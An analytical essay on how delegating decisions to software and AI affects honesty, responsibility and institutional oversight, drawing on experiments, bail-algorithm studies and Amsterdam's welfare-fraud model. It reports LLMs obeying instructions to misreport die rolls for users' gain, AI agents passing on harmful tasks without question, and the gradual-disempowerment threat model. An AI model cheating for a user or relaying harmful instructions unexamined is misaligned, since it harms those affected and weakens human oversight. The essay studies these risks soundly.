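The machines were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all of which date from 2024 or earlier. Köbis and colleagues tried six ways of making them refuse, including a general reminder that dishonesty is wrong. In the die-roll task, only an explicit ban on misreporting, added to the end of the user's own instruction, worked well on all four models. People who want to cheat are unlikely to add it. GPT-4, the oldest model, was the easiest to dissuade, so later models don't necessarily refuse more often. The percentages apply only to these four models, and researchers would have to repeat the experiments to find out how current ones behave.

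### Feeling responsible and taking the blame

If delegation lets people excuse themselves, they should feel less responsible for what happens. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 274 people who supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies.

In each emergency, participants had up to seven seconds to pick one of six possible actions or reject them all. An AI system greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one, depending on the participant's group. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash, so that all participants experienced a failure. The researchers then asked them how responsible they felt.

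Participants with a single option felt less responsible than everyone else, and felt that they had known less and done less to cause the crash. The groups with two, four and six options did not differ significantly. The paper is inconsistent about whether people shifted responsibility to the AI system. Its abstract reports no change in how they judged the system, but its results section reports a significant difference between the groups with one and six options.

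The main finding is fairly reassuring, because two options were enough to keep participants feeling responsible, and a caseworker who can accept or change a proposal has two. Participants with one option may have been right to feel less responsible, since they could do little except approve it. People rejected all the options in under 2% of decisions. A caseworker with only one option is less likely to be deceiving herself than to become a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it.

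The experiment lasted only ten decisions, though, and involved no real drone or victims. A caseworker who has approved 10,000 proposals may no longer experience "accept or change" as a choice.

An excuse can also persuade other people. When Air Berlin went bankrupt in 2017, its competitor Lufthansa raised fares and blamed its own automated booking system. The head of Germany's competition authority replied that "companies can't hide behind algorithms". In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) tested whether he was right.

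In one experiment, 149 people at a German university solved logic puzzles. Each then chose whether another participant's payment would depend on the chooser's own answers or on an agent's. The agent was a human for half the group and a program with the same error rate for the other half. Finally, participants could raise or cut the pay of the person who had made this choice for them by up to €4, setting separate amounts for success and failure.

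When a machine's failure had cost them money, participants gave the person who had delegated to it an average of €1.30, compared with €0.85 for someone who had done the task herself and failed. With human agents, the averages were €0.83 and €0.73, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Feier and colleagues conclude that people can shift blame to a machine but not to another person.

The figures don't fully support this claim. The difference in the machine group was only just statistically significant (p = 0.041), and the difference in the other group was not significant. That contrast doesn't by itself show that the groups differ, and the paper reports no direct test of whether they do. The abstract also refers to guilt, which the experiment didn't measure.

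Participants didn't exploit the leniency either. Of those offered a machine, 56% delegated, compared with 46% of those offered a human, a difference that could also be due to chance. The people most likely to delegate were those who thought they had done badly on the puzzles, and so had good reason not to rely on their own answers.

Earlier experiments that Feier and colleagues describe also cast doubt on the idea that people are eager to use machines to avoid responsibility. Gogoll and Uhl found in 2018 that people were reluctant to let an algorithm make decisions affecting others. Strobel and Kirchkamp found in 2017 that people who shared a decision about money with a machine felt about as guilty as those who shared it with a human.

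### From 25 cents to a benefits office

Participants in the die-roll task could gain at most 25 cents by cheating, and they took it only from a research budget. Someone who would take the 25 cents might be horrified to learn that her office had left a man without a bed. Participants also kept the money, whereas a manager gains nothing directly when the software closes a hostel resident's application, and her indirect reward is less definite, perhaps a met target or a quiet month.

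Köbis and colleagues cite research linking behaviour in the die-roll task to fare-dodging on public transport, misconduct at school and deceptive sales practices. These links make it more likely that the task measures honesty, but they involve individuals cheating for their own benefit, so they provide little evidence about how people supervise a system that affects others.

Institutions differ from the games in ways that could strengthen or weaken the result. An office receives appeals, audits and calls from journalists, which make ignorance harder to maintain, whereas a game ends before anyone complains. But a player in a game has no colleagues to reinforce her beliefs. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, a paper on strategic ignorance, observes that people find it much easier to keep a biased belief when all their peers share it. If everyone in the department calls people who reply late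 "non-responders", the manager has little reason to wonder who they are.

Institutions also choose which machines to buy, usually based on past results. In a supplementary experiment, Köbis and colleagues let people choose an agent after seeing how it had reported earlier die rolls. Participants preferred dishonest agents, and were more willing to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. A buyer who picks the program with the best figures without asking how it achieves them may be making a similar choice.

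One of their business examples is rent-setting software that was marketed as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price". The US Justice Department sued its maker, RealPage, in 2024 over what it called an algorithmic pricing scheme. A landlord could profit from such a scheme without typing an instruction to fix prices. The lawsuit alone can't show whether landlords suspected something and preferred not to ask, or never thought about it.

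Documents might show whether a manager was avoiding the answer. If an analyst in the benefits office offered to break the closures down by address and the manager said there was no need, she was avoiding it. If nobody ever raised the matter, fading or ordinary ignorance is more likely. Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person. A program can log who set its target and when, while a spoken hint to a subordinate leaves no record. Such a log makes later denials less plausible than they seemed at the time of delegation.

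The right remedy depends on which of these is happening. A threat of punishment might prompt a manager to check if she suspects the truth but would rather not confirm it. If she no longer sees a moral question, the threat could make the closures look even more like a matter of costs. Putting the closure rate for each address on the monthly page would help in both cases, because she would no longer have to ask for it. If she then left the rule in place, her superiors could hold her accountable for that decision.

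## The view that institutions lose the people who noticed and objected

Showing the manager the closure rate for each address would help, but somebody would first have to realise that addresses matter. The five caseworkers might have, since they had met men from the hostel, but they now work elsewhere. Even if the manager has excellent moral judgement and wants to know about any harm her office does, she sees only totals. The technician who maintains the software sees whether it runs, and the appeals clerk sees one case at a time, so all three could be conscientious and the office would still miss the pattern.

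On this view, the organisation has a blind spot even if everyone in it stays alert. People hired to process forms also see who comes to the counter, discuss it with colleagues, complain about bad rules and sometimes refuse to apply them. None of this is in their job description, so when software takes over the forms, nobody thinks to replace these other activities.

### From the counter to the code

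*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how two Dutch agencies went through this change. Both began with street-level bureaucrats, the political scientist Michael Lipsky's term for public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion. They then became screen-level bureaucracies, where officials work through a program that leaves them little choice. By 2002 they were turning into system-level bureaucracies, where no official handles an ordinary case.

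One of the agencies awarded student grants. Its officials used to decide whether each applicant was gifted enough and poor enough to qualify. Most officials knew their applicants, because largely the same students applied every year. They sometimes phoned students to ask how they were getting on.

Computers arrived in the mid-1960s and at first only stored records and printed decisions. Automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, so the rules became more exact and officials had less leeway. By the early 1980s, officials did little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in the students' forms and the computer decided. A person assessed an application only if the student lodged a formal objection.

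Speeding fines changed more abruptly. Until 1990, a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign had been missing. Under the new system, a camera photographed the number plate and a computer issued a fixed fine. The law no longer allowed a reduction for a missing sign, and at first the notice didn't give the collection agency's telephone number.

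Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion moved to the people who design the systems. Somebody still has to define vague terms and decide how one agency's data should feed into another's. The designers of the student grants system, for example, had to interpret the rules on travel expenses, and an administrative court later rejected their interpretation. Unlike a caseworker, who uses her discretion on the person in front of her, a designer makes choices for a whole category of people, usually without meeting any of them.

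Dutch politicians approved the new regulations and the computer budgets. According to Bovens and Zouridis, they never openly debated whether they wanted the transformation as a whole.

The old system had its own injustices. Officials might give a girl a smaller grant than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and a head of department who saw a student arrive by car decided the student could pay for his own education. Bovens and Zouridis welcome the end of this arbitrariness, but they think excessive rigidity can be arbitrary too, because it ignores the circumstances of the case. They propose hardship clauses, panels of clients who review the system, and public access to the decision rules.

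Around 1996, after many complaints from students, the grants agency's management concluded that it had lost sight of the "customer" and began another reorganisation. So an organisation can recover some of what it has lost, though this one took about ten years and relied on students to complain.

Two agencies are too few to show how common the pattern is. Bovens and Zouridis limit their claim to large organisations that process thousands of cases under detailed legal rules, and leave open whether it applies to teaching, nursing or policing. Zouridis and Bovens (2020) later restate the idea and apply it to public organisations that use data science.

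### Rules that change in translation

The designers may not realise that they are making policy. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the legal scholar Danielle Citron argues that programmers routinely change the substance of rules when they translate them into code. She points out that programming languages have a smaller vocabulary than human ones and that programmers seldom know much about welfare law. Yes-or-no questions are also easier to code than rules that require weighing several factors.

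American food stamps, which help poor households buy food, show how this can happen. At the time, federal law limited unemployed adults without children to three months of food stamps, with six exceptions that referred to other exceptions, which referred to still others. A programmer under pressure might code the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions. A caseworker could make the same mistake, but it would affect only her own clients.

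Citron's main example is Colorado's benefits system. State employees coded the rules, and a private company built the software that applied them. Between September 2004 and April 2007, the system contained more than 900 incorrect rules. One denied Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that weren't in any law. Another wrongly denied it to pregnant women. Others granted benefits wrongly, such as food stamps to students who didn't qualify. According to Citron, the errors led to hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations.

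This can happen without anyone intending it. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) attributes the wrong rules in benefits systems more often to mistakes or inattention than to intent. The figures don't show that Colorado's caseworkers made fewer mistakes before the system arrived, and Citron chose her cases because they were failures.

Colorado only partly fits the idea that institutions stop noticing. Caseworkers reviewed and finalised the system's decisions, and many errors got past them. But they knew about many errors too, since they entered fictitious data to get round them, and officials published 5,943 pages of such workarounds. A Denver newspaper reported the problem with cancer patients in May 2005, yet the programmers didn't correct the rule until March 2007. Before the system, a caseworker who knew the law could have applied it, but caseworkers had now lost the power to act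 on what they knew.

Florida's system is a better example of a blind spot. In 2005 people could apply for public assistance only online, and they had to choose their status from a menu. The menu had no option for a relative applying on behalf of a child, although state law entitled such relatives to apply. Because these relatives couldn't submit an application, caseworkers had no refusal to overrule, and the families wouldn't have appeared in any count of wrong decisions.

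Automation often removes staff as well as discretion. Citron reports that Florida cut the workforce of the department concerned by 43% after automating, and that Texas expected to cut 60% of its eligibility workers within two years. Staff shortages can also come first. *Evaluation as Due Process*, by Ho, Martin and colleagues, describes understaffed American state agencies that are trying out AI in benefits administration. If an agency dismisses caseworkers because it has the software, delegation is at least part of the cause of the blind spot, whereas if a legislature dismisses them first and the software only fills the gap, the cause is the dismissals.

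### What an accuracy figure leaves out

A manager who no longer hears from caseworkers may rely on a dashboard of summary figures. Suppose an agency makes one decision about each of 10,000 people, 500 of whom belong to a small group, such as people without a fixed address. The software wrongly refuses 20% of that group and 1% of everyone else.

| | Decisions | Wrongly refused | Rate | Share of all errors |
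|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small group | 500 | 100 | 20% | 51% |
| Everyone else | 9,500 | 95 | 1% | 49% |
| Total | 10,000 | 195 | 1.95% | 100% |

The dashboard accurately shows that about 98% of decisions are correct. But half of the errors fall on 5% of the people, who are about 20 times as likely as everyone else to be affected by one.

Reported accuracy can improve while results get worse for the small group. If an update cuts the error rate for everyone else from 1% to 0.6%, their errors fall from 95 to 57. If the same update raises the small group's rate from 20% to 26%, its errors rise from 100 to 130. The total falls from 195 to 187, so reported accuracy rises slightly, from 98.05% to 98.13%, and a manager whose bonus depended on that figure would receive it.

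A spot check of 100 random files might not reveal the pattern, because the manager would expect to find only about two errors, one in each group.

The example also assumes that the agency knows which decisions are wrong. An agency that learns of its mistakes only from successful appeals would miss many of them. If 10% of those wrongly refused in the small group appeal and win, compared with 40% of those wrongly refused elsewhere, the agency would count 10 errors in the small group and 38 elsewhere. Its dashboard would show 99.5% accuracy, and even a breakdown by group would put only about a fifth of the known errors in the small group.

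Human staff might have missed the pattern too, as in the benefits office. If 20 caseworkers shared the 10,000 cases at random and made the same errors, each would handle about 25 people from the small group and wrongly refuse five of them. If one caseworker handled the whole group, she would see 100 wrongful refusals and might start to wonder why. How much an organisation loses by automating therefore depends on how it used to divide the work. The old Dutch grants office, where officials dealt with the same students year after year, had more to lose than an office that gave each file to whoever was free.

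### Many hands and no one to answer

When the harm does come to light, somebody has to explain it and put it right. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in computerised societies, which she revisits with Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022). Companies may treat software errors as unavoidable, people may blame the computer as if it were a moral agent, and the industry may own software without being liable for it. The fourth barrier is "many hands", the difficulty of assigning moral responsibility for an outcome that many people helped to cause.

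In the benefits office case, a legislator approved the fourteen-day rule and an official chose to count from the date of posting. A programmer coded the rule, a supplier sold the program, and the manager removed the interviews. Each can truthfully say that the hostel resident would have kept his payments if someone else had acted differently.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* explains that Nissenbaum was concerned with answerability, not just with who must legally pay for the harm. The office could compensate the man without anyone finding out why he lost his money. Without that explanation, the next resident would lose money under the same rule.

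One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the mid-1980s, several fatal. The manufacturer told a hospital in Tyler, Texas, that its machine couldn't have caused an overdose. After a second accident there, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the machine's operator until they could reproduce the fault. An institution that had removed both of them might have gone on believing the manufacturer.

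In the problem of many hands, many people contributed, and it is hard to say how much each should answer for. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a different problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). People normally hold someone responsible for a machine only if that person could control it and foresee what it would do. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may do things that neither its maker nor its user could have predicted. Matthias concluded that nobody then meets the usual conditions for blame.

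The benefits office has no such gap, because its software applies a rule that people chose and could have tested. A learning system comes closer to having one. Ho and colleagues mention an agency's claim that its system had taught itself all of the state's eligibility rules. If that were true, no programmer would have interpreted the rules, so none could explain a mistaken interpretation. But critics of Matthias can reply that someone still chose to let an unpredictable system decide people's benefits, and that person can answer for the choice.

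Sometimes blame falls too easily on the human operator, whom the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) she argues that human operators can end up protecting the reputation of the technological system.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The indicator on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the valve a command to close, but the operators took it to mean the valve had closed. Believing the reactor had too much water, they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. The presidential commission on the accident called the operators' actions the main factor that made it serious, but also blamed their training, the procedures and the design of the control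 room.

The benefits office has a similar indicator. Its records show that a letter was sent, but not whether the man it was meant for received it. If a journalist took up his story, the office might blame and discipline the last caseworker named on the file, and keep using the same indicator.

### When machines delegate to machines

The chain from manager to applicant may soon include more software and fewer people. An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in several steps, some of which it may hand to other agents. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind consider what happens as these chains lengthen. They borrow the idea of a "zone of indifference" from the study of organisations. This is the range of instructions that someone who accepts an authority carries out without thinking about whether they are right.

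Tomašev and colleagues argue that safety training and system instructions set the limits of this zone for current AI systems, and that a system will generally comply with a request that breaks no firm rule. Suppose the benefits manager tells an agent to reduce the backlog. That agent asks a second to find files that are ready to close, and the second tells a third to close every file with no reply after fourteen days. Each request looks harmless. A clerk in the middle of the chain might have mentioned that the hostel's post was late again, but each agent passes the task on as what Tomašev and colleagues call an "unthinking router".

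They propose adding some friction by having agents recognise when a request is technically safe but ambiguous in context, and then question whoever made it or ask a person to check. They also want strict roles for each agent and records that show who did what, because otherwise responsibility spreads so widely that nobody can locate it.

This is a design proposal, and the risk it addresses has been predicted but not measured. It does show that the loss of objectors needn't be permanent, since engineers could build machines that object. Organisations might not buy them, though. An agent that stops to ask slows the work down, and people who must check long chains of reasoning become a bottleneck, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge. In the die-roll experiments, people who chose agents based on their past reports preferred the dishonest ones.

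### Societies that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest version of the claim. It argues that economies, cultures and states currently serve human interests reasonably well, but don't do so inherently. People influence these systems deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and also simply because the systems can't run without human work and thought. According to the paper, this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

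Governments depend on taxes from people who work, which gives them a reason to educate those people and listen to them. They also depend on officials, who apply the law with some judgement, and on soldiers and police, who can question or refuse orders. Even a totalitarian government has to staff its security forces with human beings, and it can't antagonise them too much.

AI could remove institutions' dependence on human participation even if no machine sought power. Governments would adopt it because it was cheaper and faster, or because rival states had done so. They might also value its obedience, since successfully controlled AI officials wouldn't take bribes or defy orders out of personal conviction. As human participation shrank, institutions would have less reason to serve people, and fewer insiders could stop them when they failed to do so.

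Kulveit and colleagues expect people's loss of influence in one system to spread to others. For example, a company that no longer needs workers can use its profits to shape the law. A state that supports citizens who have lost their jobs also gains leverage over them. People might at first live comfortably while losing their say. In the worst case, they could no longer secure basic necessities, which might lead to human extinction.

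The number of people involved might affect whether anyone objects. If each of 100 officials independently had a 2% chance of objecting to a harmful order, the chance that at least one would object would be about 87%. For a team of five designers with the same individual odds, it would be about 10%. Real officials aren't independent, because they influence one another. One objector among 100 may also achieve nothing, whereas one designer might be able to stop the whole scheme.

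The historical evidence for this view is mixed. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and can therefore be less attentive to their citizens. Norway has a great deal of oil and remains a democracy, which suggests that institutions built earlier can outlast the state's dependence on its citizens, even though that dependence helped create them. Needing human staff has also never been a reliable safeguard. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that states run entirely by people have committed genocide. They claim only that a state that still depends on people eventually collapses if it fails to meet basic human needs.

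The economist Tyler Cowen replied within weeks in *Gradual Empowerment?*, a post on his blog Marginal Revolution. He called the argument one of the smarter ones he had seen but was "very far from convinced", and asked when humans had ever been in control. He thought a lone individual has almost no bargaining power against a society united against him, with or without AI, but that societies rarely exploit this because their members don't collude enough. Cowen saw no real argument that a critical mass of AI systems would collude against humans, and thought systems in China and America were unlikely to cooperate much. He expected decentralised AI, plenty of human ownership and "checks and balances forever".

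The point about collusion is the weaker part of this reply. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, the harm comes from competition, as each firm or government replaces people to keep up with the rest, and this requires no collusion. Cowen's point about ownership is stronger. If millions of people own AI systems and earn money from them, they keep some economic power even when nobody needs their labour. But they would still have lost their places inside the institutions, and a shareholder in the company that supplied the benefits software is no better placed than anyone else to notice the late post.

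Other critics dispute Kulveit and colleagues' starting assumption that institutions are "fairly aligned" with what people want, and ask how anyone established it. Kulveit and colleagues don't claim that institutions are fully aligned, or just. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 policy questions in the United States and found that when most citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the citizens generally lost. These critics argue that before AI arrived, schools, news media and governments had already drifted away from the public's interests, and people had become worse at noticing.

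These critics think a society already poor at recognising its problems will come to depend on AI faster and find it harder to reverse course. But if institutions staffed by people were already ignoring the public, replacing the staff may harm the public less than Kulveit and colleagues fear.

Researchers could use a single agency's files to count how often officials made exceptions before automation, and for whom. If the officials had regularly kept applications open for people like the hostel resident, the agency lost something when they left, but he lost very little if they had reserved their exceptions for articulate, well-dressed applicants.

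## The view that machines reveal what human judgement hid

If a count of the old files showed that the caseworkers had kept applications open mainly for articulate, well-dressed people, the caseworkers themselves might be surprised. They never recorded why they believed one excuse and doubted another. If asked years later, they would probably give sensible, sincere reasons that had little to do with how they had actually decided.

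Defenders of delegation compare the software with the officials who used to decide, not with an imaginary official who notices everything. Those officials were inconsistent, couldn't fully explain their decisions and left few records. A caseworker who disliked a hostel resident could refuse him without anyone, perhaps even herself, knowing why.

### Reasons that people can't report

In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019), Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues make this case through American discrimination law. A woman who sues a firm for rejecting her has to show how it chose. The hiring manager may lie, or he may not know his own reasons, because people make many choices automatically and construct their reasons afterwards. Kleinberg and colleagues cite a jobs website's eye-tracking study in which recruiters spent an average of six seconds on each CV, and nobody could reconstruct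 such a quick decision in court two years later.

Judges' decisions about whom to jail before trial contain patterns that nobody had reported. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, found that an algorithm that saw only a defendant's mug shot accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in these decisions. They then asked people to describe how faces the algorithm rated more likely to lead to jail differed from those it rated less likely. The descriptions yielded two features, how well groomed the defendant looked and how heavy his face was. The researchers report that race and other demographic facts didn't explain the pattern, and that even experts hadn't known about it.

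This doesn't prove that the face itself influenced the judges. A well-groomed defendant may also have a home to go back to, or a lawyer who prepared him for the hearing. But interviews with judges would probably not have uncovered the pattern.

Judges also seem to sort defendants by risk inconsistently. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, describes judges who released defendants with a predicted 75% risk of crime at nearly the same rate as those with a 48% risk. The additional people jailed by stricter judges came from across the whole range of risk, not just the top. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, the economist Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. This figure is a minimum, so it doesn't show that the other 80% predict well.

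### Stating the aim and changing one fact at a time

Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish two programs that people often treat as one. A "trainer" uses past cases to find what predicted some outcome, such as good performance at work. It produces a "screener", which scores new applicants from their details. People choose the outcome, the information available and the training method, and these choices determine the screener more or less mechanically. If the screener discriminates, an investigator can look for the cause in those choices.

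A training algorithm needs an outcome to predict, so its builders have to pick one. A police chief can say he wants good officers without defining "good", but someone building a program to rank recruits has to decide whether a good officer makes many arrests or gets on well with the neighbourhood. That choice affects which recruits the program favours, and a lawyer can ask whether it was reasonable.

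An investigator can also run the same applicant through the screener twice, changing one fact. If a woman's score rises when the investigator changes only her sex, the program is using sex against her. Investigators can't run this test on a hiring manager, because they can't change only the applicant's sex or erase the manager's memory of the first interview. These experiments don't require investigators to read the code. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that reading it can't reveal everything a program will do.

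In the benefits office, however, this test would miss the harm. If an investigator changed the hostel resident's address to a private flat, the program would still close his file, because it uses only the date of his reply. To detect the harm, she would have to compare closure rates by address. Kleinberg and colleagues recognise the general problem that a program not given race or sex may use another fact closely correlated with either.

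Kleinberg and colleagues also say that the benefits depend on organisations storing their programs and training data and letting outsiders experiment on them. Without these safeguards, they warn, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now.

### The New York bail study

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) uses records of bail decisions in New York City to compare judges with an algorithm. Bail suits the comparison because a judge has to predict what a defendant will do if released, and the records show what released defendants went on to do. The researchers trained the algorithm to make the same prediction, then simulated a policy of jailing the defendants with the highest predicted risk first.

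The simulated policy reduced crime by up to 24.7% when it jailed as many people as the judges had. It could jail up to 41.9% fewer people while keeping crime at the same level. The policy could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* points out that Black and Hispanic people stood to gain most because they made up nine in ten of the city's jail inmates.

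These estimates describe a policy that no court had tried. They are also subject to the selective-labels problem. Researchers can see whether a defendant reoffended only if a judge released him, so the judges' decisions determine which outcomes the algorithm can learn from.

Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. A judge releases the 60 who have relatives in the courtroom and jails the 40 who came alone. Six of the 60 reoffend, which is 10%. The algorithm's data don't include the relatives or any outcomes for the 40, so it estimates a 10% risk for everyone with that record. If 30% of the 40 would have reoffended, releasing all 100 would result in 18 reoffending, not the 10 the algorithm predicts.

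The near-random assignment of cases to judges offers a partial solution. Suppose a more lenient judge receives a similar group of 100 and releases 80, including everyone whom the stricter judge would have released. If 12 of the 80 reoffend, compared with six of the stricter judge's 60, then six of the extra 20 must have reoffended, a rate of 30%. Researchers can then see that the algorithm's estimate for those 20 was too low. But they still can't tell how many of the remaining 20, whom both judges would have jailed, would have reoffended.

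The bail study used this near-random assignment as one way to address the problem, so its estimates don't simply assume that jailed defendants resemble released ones. Researchers are still working on the general problem. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only a range of possible answers when judges act on information missing from the data. A single answer requires the stronger assumption that the recorded facts account for whose outcomes are missing.

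The problem extends beyond courts, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes it as pervasive wherever earlier decisions screened people in or out. It also affects human judgement, since a judge never learns whether a man she jailed would have stayed out of trouble. She may become stricter if she sees only the failures among those she released.

### Later evidence from courts

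New York later introduced its own algorithm. ideas42's *Redesigning NYC's Pretrial Release Assessment* says that Crime Lab New York and the consultancy Luminosity analysed over 1.6 million cases to build it, and that courts have used it since January 2020. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), two of the bail study's five authors, acknowledged funding to the University of Chicago Crime Lab for building the city's algorithm. Some of the strongest advocates of such tools therefore have ties to their development.

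New York law makes return to court the aim of bail decisions, and New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment predicts whether defendants will return. Goh, Rempel and Weill (2025), in *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment*, examined 251,917 arraignments (first court hearings) from 2021 to 2023. The tool recommended release without bail or supervision for 88% of defendants, but judges granted it to 25% of those charged with violent felonies, 42% with other felonies and 78% with misdemeanours.

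| | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool recommended release, all charges | 87% | 88% | 85% |
| Judge followed a release recommendation, violent felonies | 26% | 32% | 43% |
| Judge set bail or detained despite that recommendation, violent felonies | 44% | 39% | 29% |

After Goh and colleagues allowed for other differences between cases, the gap between Black and white defendants fell from 17 percentage points to 9. They argue that judges gave too much weight to criminal history and unstable housing, which the tool had already taken into account. Judges were about half as likely to follow the tool's recommendation to release people with no current address as they were for people with long-settled addresses.

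The recommendations let researchers compare the judges' decisions with the tool's. Without them, a court could have answered that the groups differed in risk. But judges may have known relevant facts that the tool didn't use, and the tool leaves out factors that the law lists for them to consider. The records also don't show whether judges looked at the recommendations. Of the people whom the tool recommended for release and judges released, 90% attended every court date, but this doesn't directly show what the people whom judges detained would have done.

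*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that was less favourable to the machine. Judges saw a risk tool's recommendation in some of the 1,891 cases in the interim data and not in the others. When they saw it, their decisions agreed with it about 5.6 percentage points more often but were no more accurate. The tool alone would have done worse than the judges, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have caused no trouble.

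The Wisconsin tool used the defendant's age and nine facts about criminal history, and a fixed formula turned the scores into a recommendation. Its failure shows that a court can't assume a tool it buys will outperform its judges, though it doesn't refute the New York simulation, which tested a different algorithm on different cases. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that judges vary too. In one city, 90% of them did worse than the tool when they overrode it, and 10% did better.

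Laboratory results suggest one reason for such differences. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) repeated an experiment in which ordinary people had predicted reoffending as accurately as an algorithm. The result was nearly the same under similar conditions, but algorithms were more accurate than people on three other datasets. The gap was especially large when people weren't told immediately whether they had been right, and judges rarely find out quickly.

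### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair algorithm

Amsterdam did much of what advocates of careful delegation recommend, then let outsiders examine the result. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025), by journalists who obtained the city's records, describes how the city began designing a system called Smart Check in 2019.

Caseworkers in Amsterdam read each welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators. The investigators can demand bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit her home unannounced. They find no wrongdoing in more than half of these investigations, but the applicant may have waited longer for money she needs. The city hoped that software could take over the first check and send investigators fewer applications, a larger share of which contained real errors.

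Smart Check learned from 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant, including assets, past benefits and the number of addresses on file, to produce a risk score. Its designers chose a type of model that lets people see how each fact affects the score. They left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid facts, such as postcodes, that might stand in for ethnicity.

The city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an audit by Lighthouse Reports, one of the newsrooms behind the article, compares the results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on four measures.

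| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks harsher on non-Dutch applicants in every row except the bottom one, where it looks harsher on Dutch applicants. The city chose to measure the share of all applicants wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as people with a Western one.

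The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before they automate. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants and women. This comparison depends on investigators' judgements about which applications deserved investigation, and the city admitted that those judgements were partly subjective. The test was still Amsterdam's first measurement of this bias in the old process.

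The team then tried to remove the model's bias against migrants by making past errors by non-Western applicants count for less in training, and those by Western applicants for more. The gap on the city's chosen measure almost disappeared, and internal tests suggested the model was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. But the gap in the table's bottom row grew, and so did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants.

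The Participation Council, a group of 15 benefit recipients and advocates who advise the city, persuaded it to drop some of the facts it had planned to use in the algorithm, including age. In March 2022 the council still asked the city to abandon the experiment. It thought the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

The city went ahead with a pilot on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. The model flagged more people than intended and was no better than the caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. Its bias had also reversed. It now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men.

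Lighthouse Reports offers a likely explanation for why the model flagged too many people. More than half of the past cases in the training data had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with. This is the selective-labels problem again, since the city had outcomes only for people someone had already chosen to investigate. Raising the score needed for a flag could have reduced the number of flags, but it wouldn't necessarily have corrected the reversed bias, which the audit doesn't explain.

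The two accounts disagree about the pilot's design. The article says that a person reviewed each application alongside the model, while the audit says that the model replaced the caseworkers, so the city couldn't compare their decisions. If the audit is right, the claim that the model did no better than people rests on a comparison with their earlier performance.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it hard to justify a system with "enormous bias". The project manager, Paul de Koning, had wanted to test it for about another 12 months. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

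Amsterdam then returned to the caseworkers, whose bias it had measured. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, objected that going back was also a decision. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human officials. Chen's question is reasonable, because the city tried to correct the model's bias but made no systematic attempt to correct the caseworkers'.

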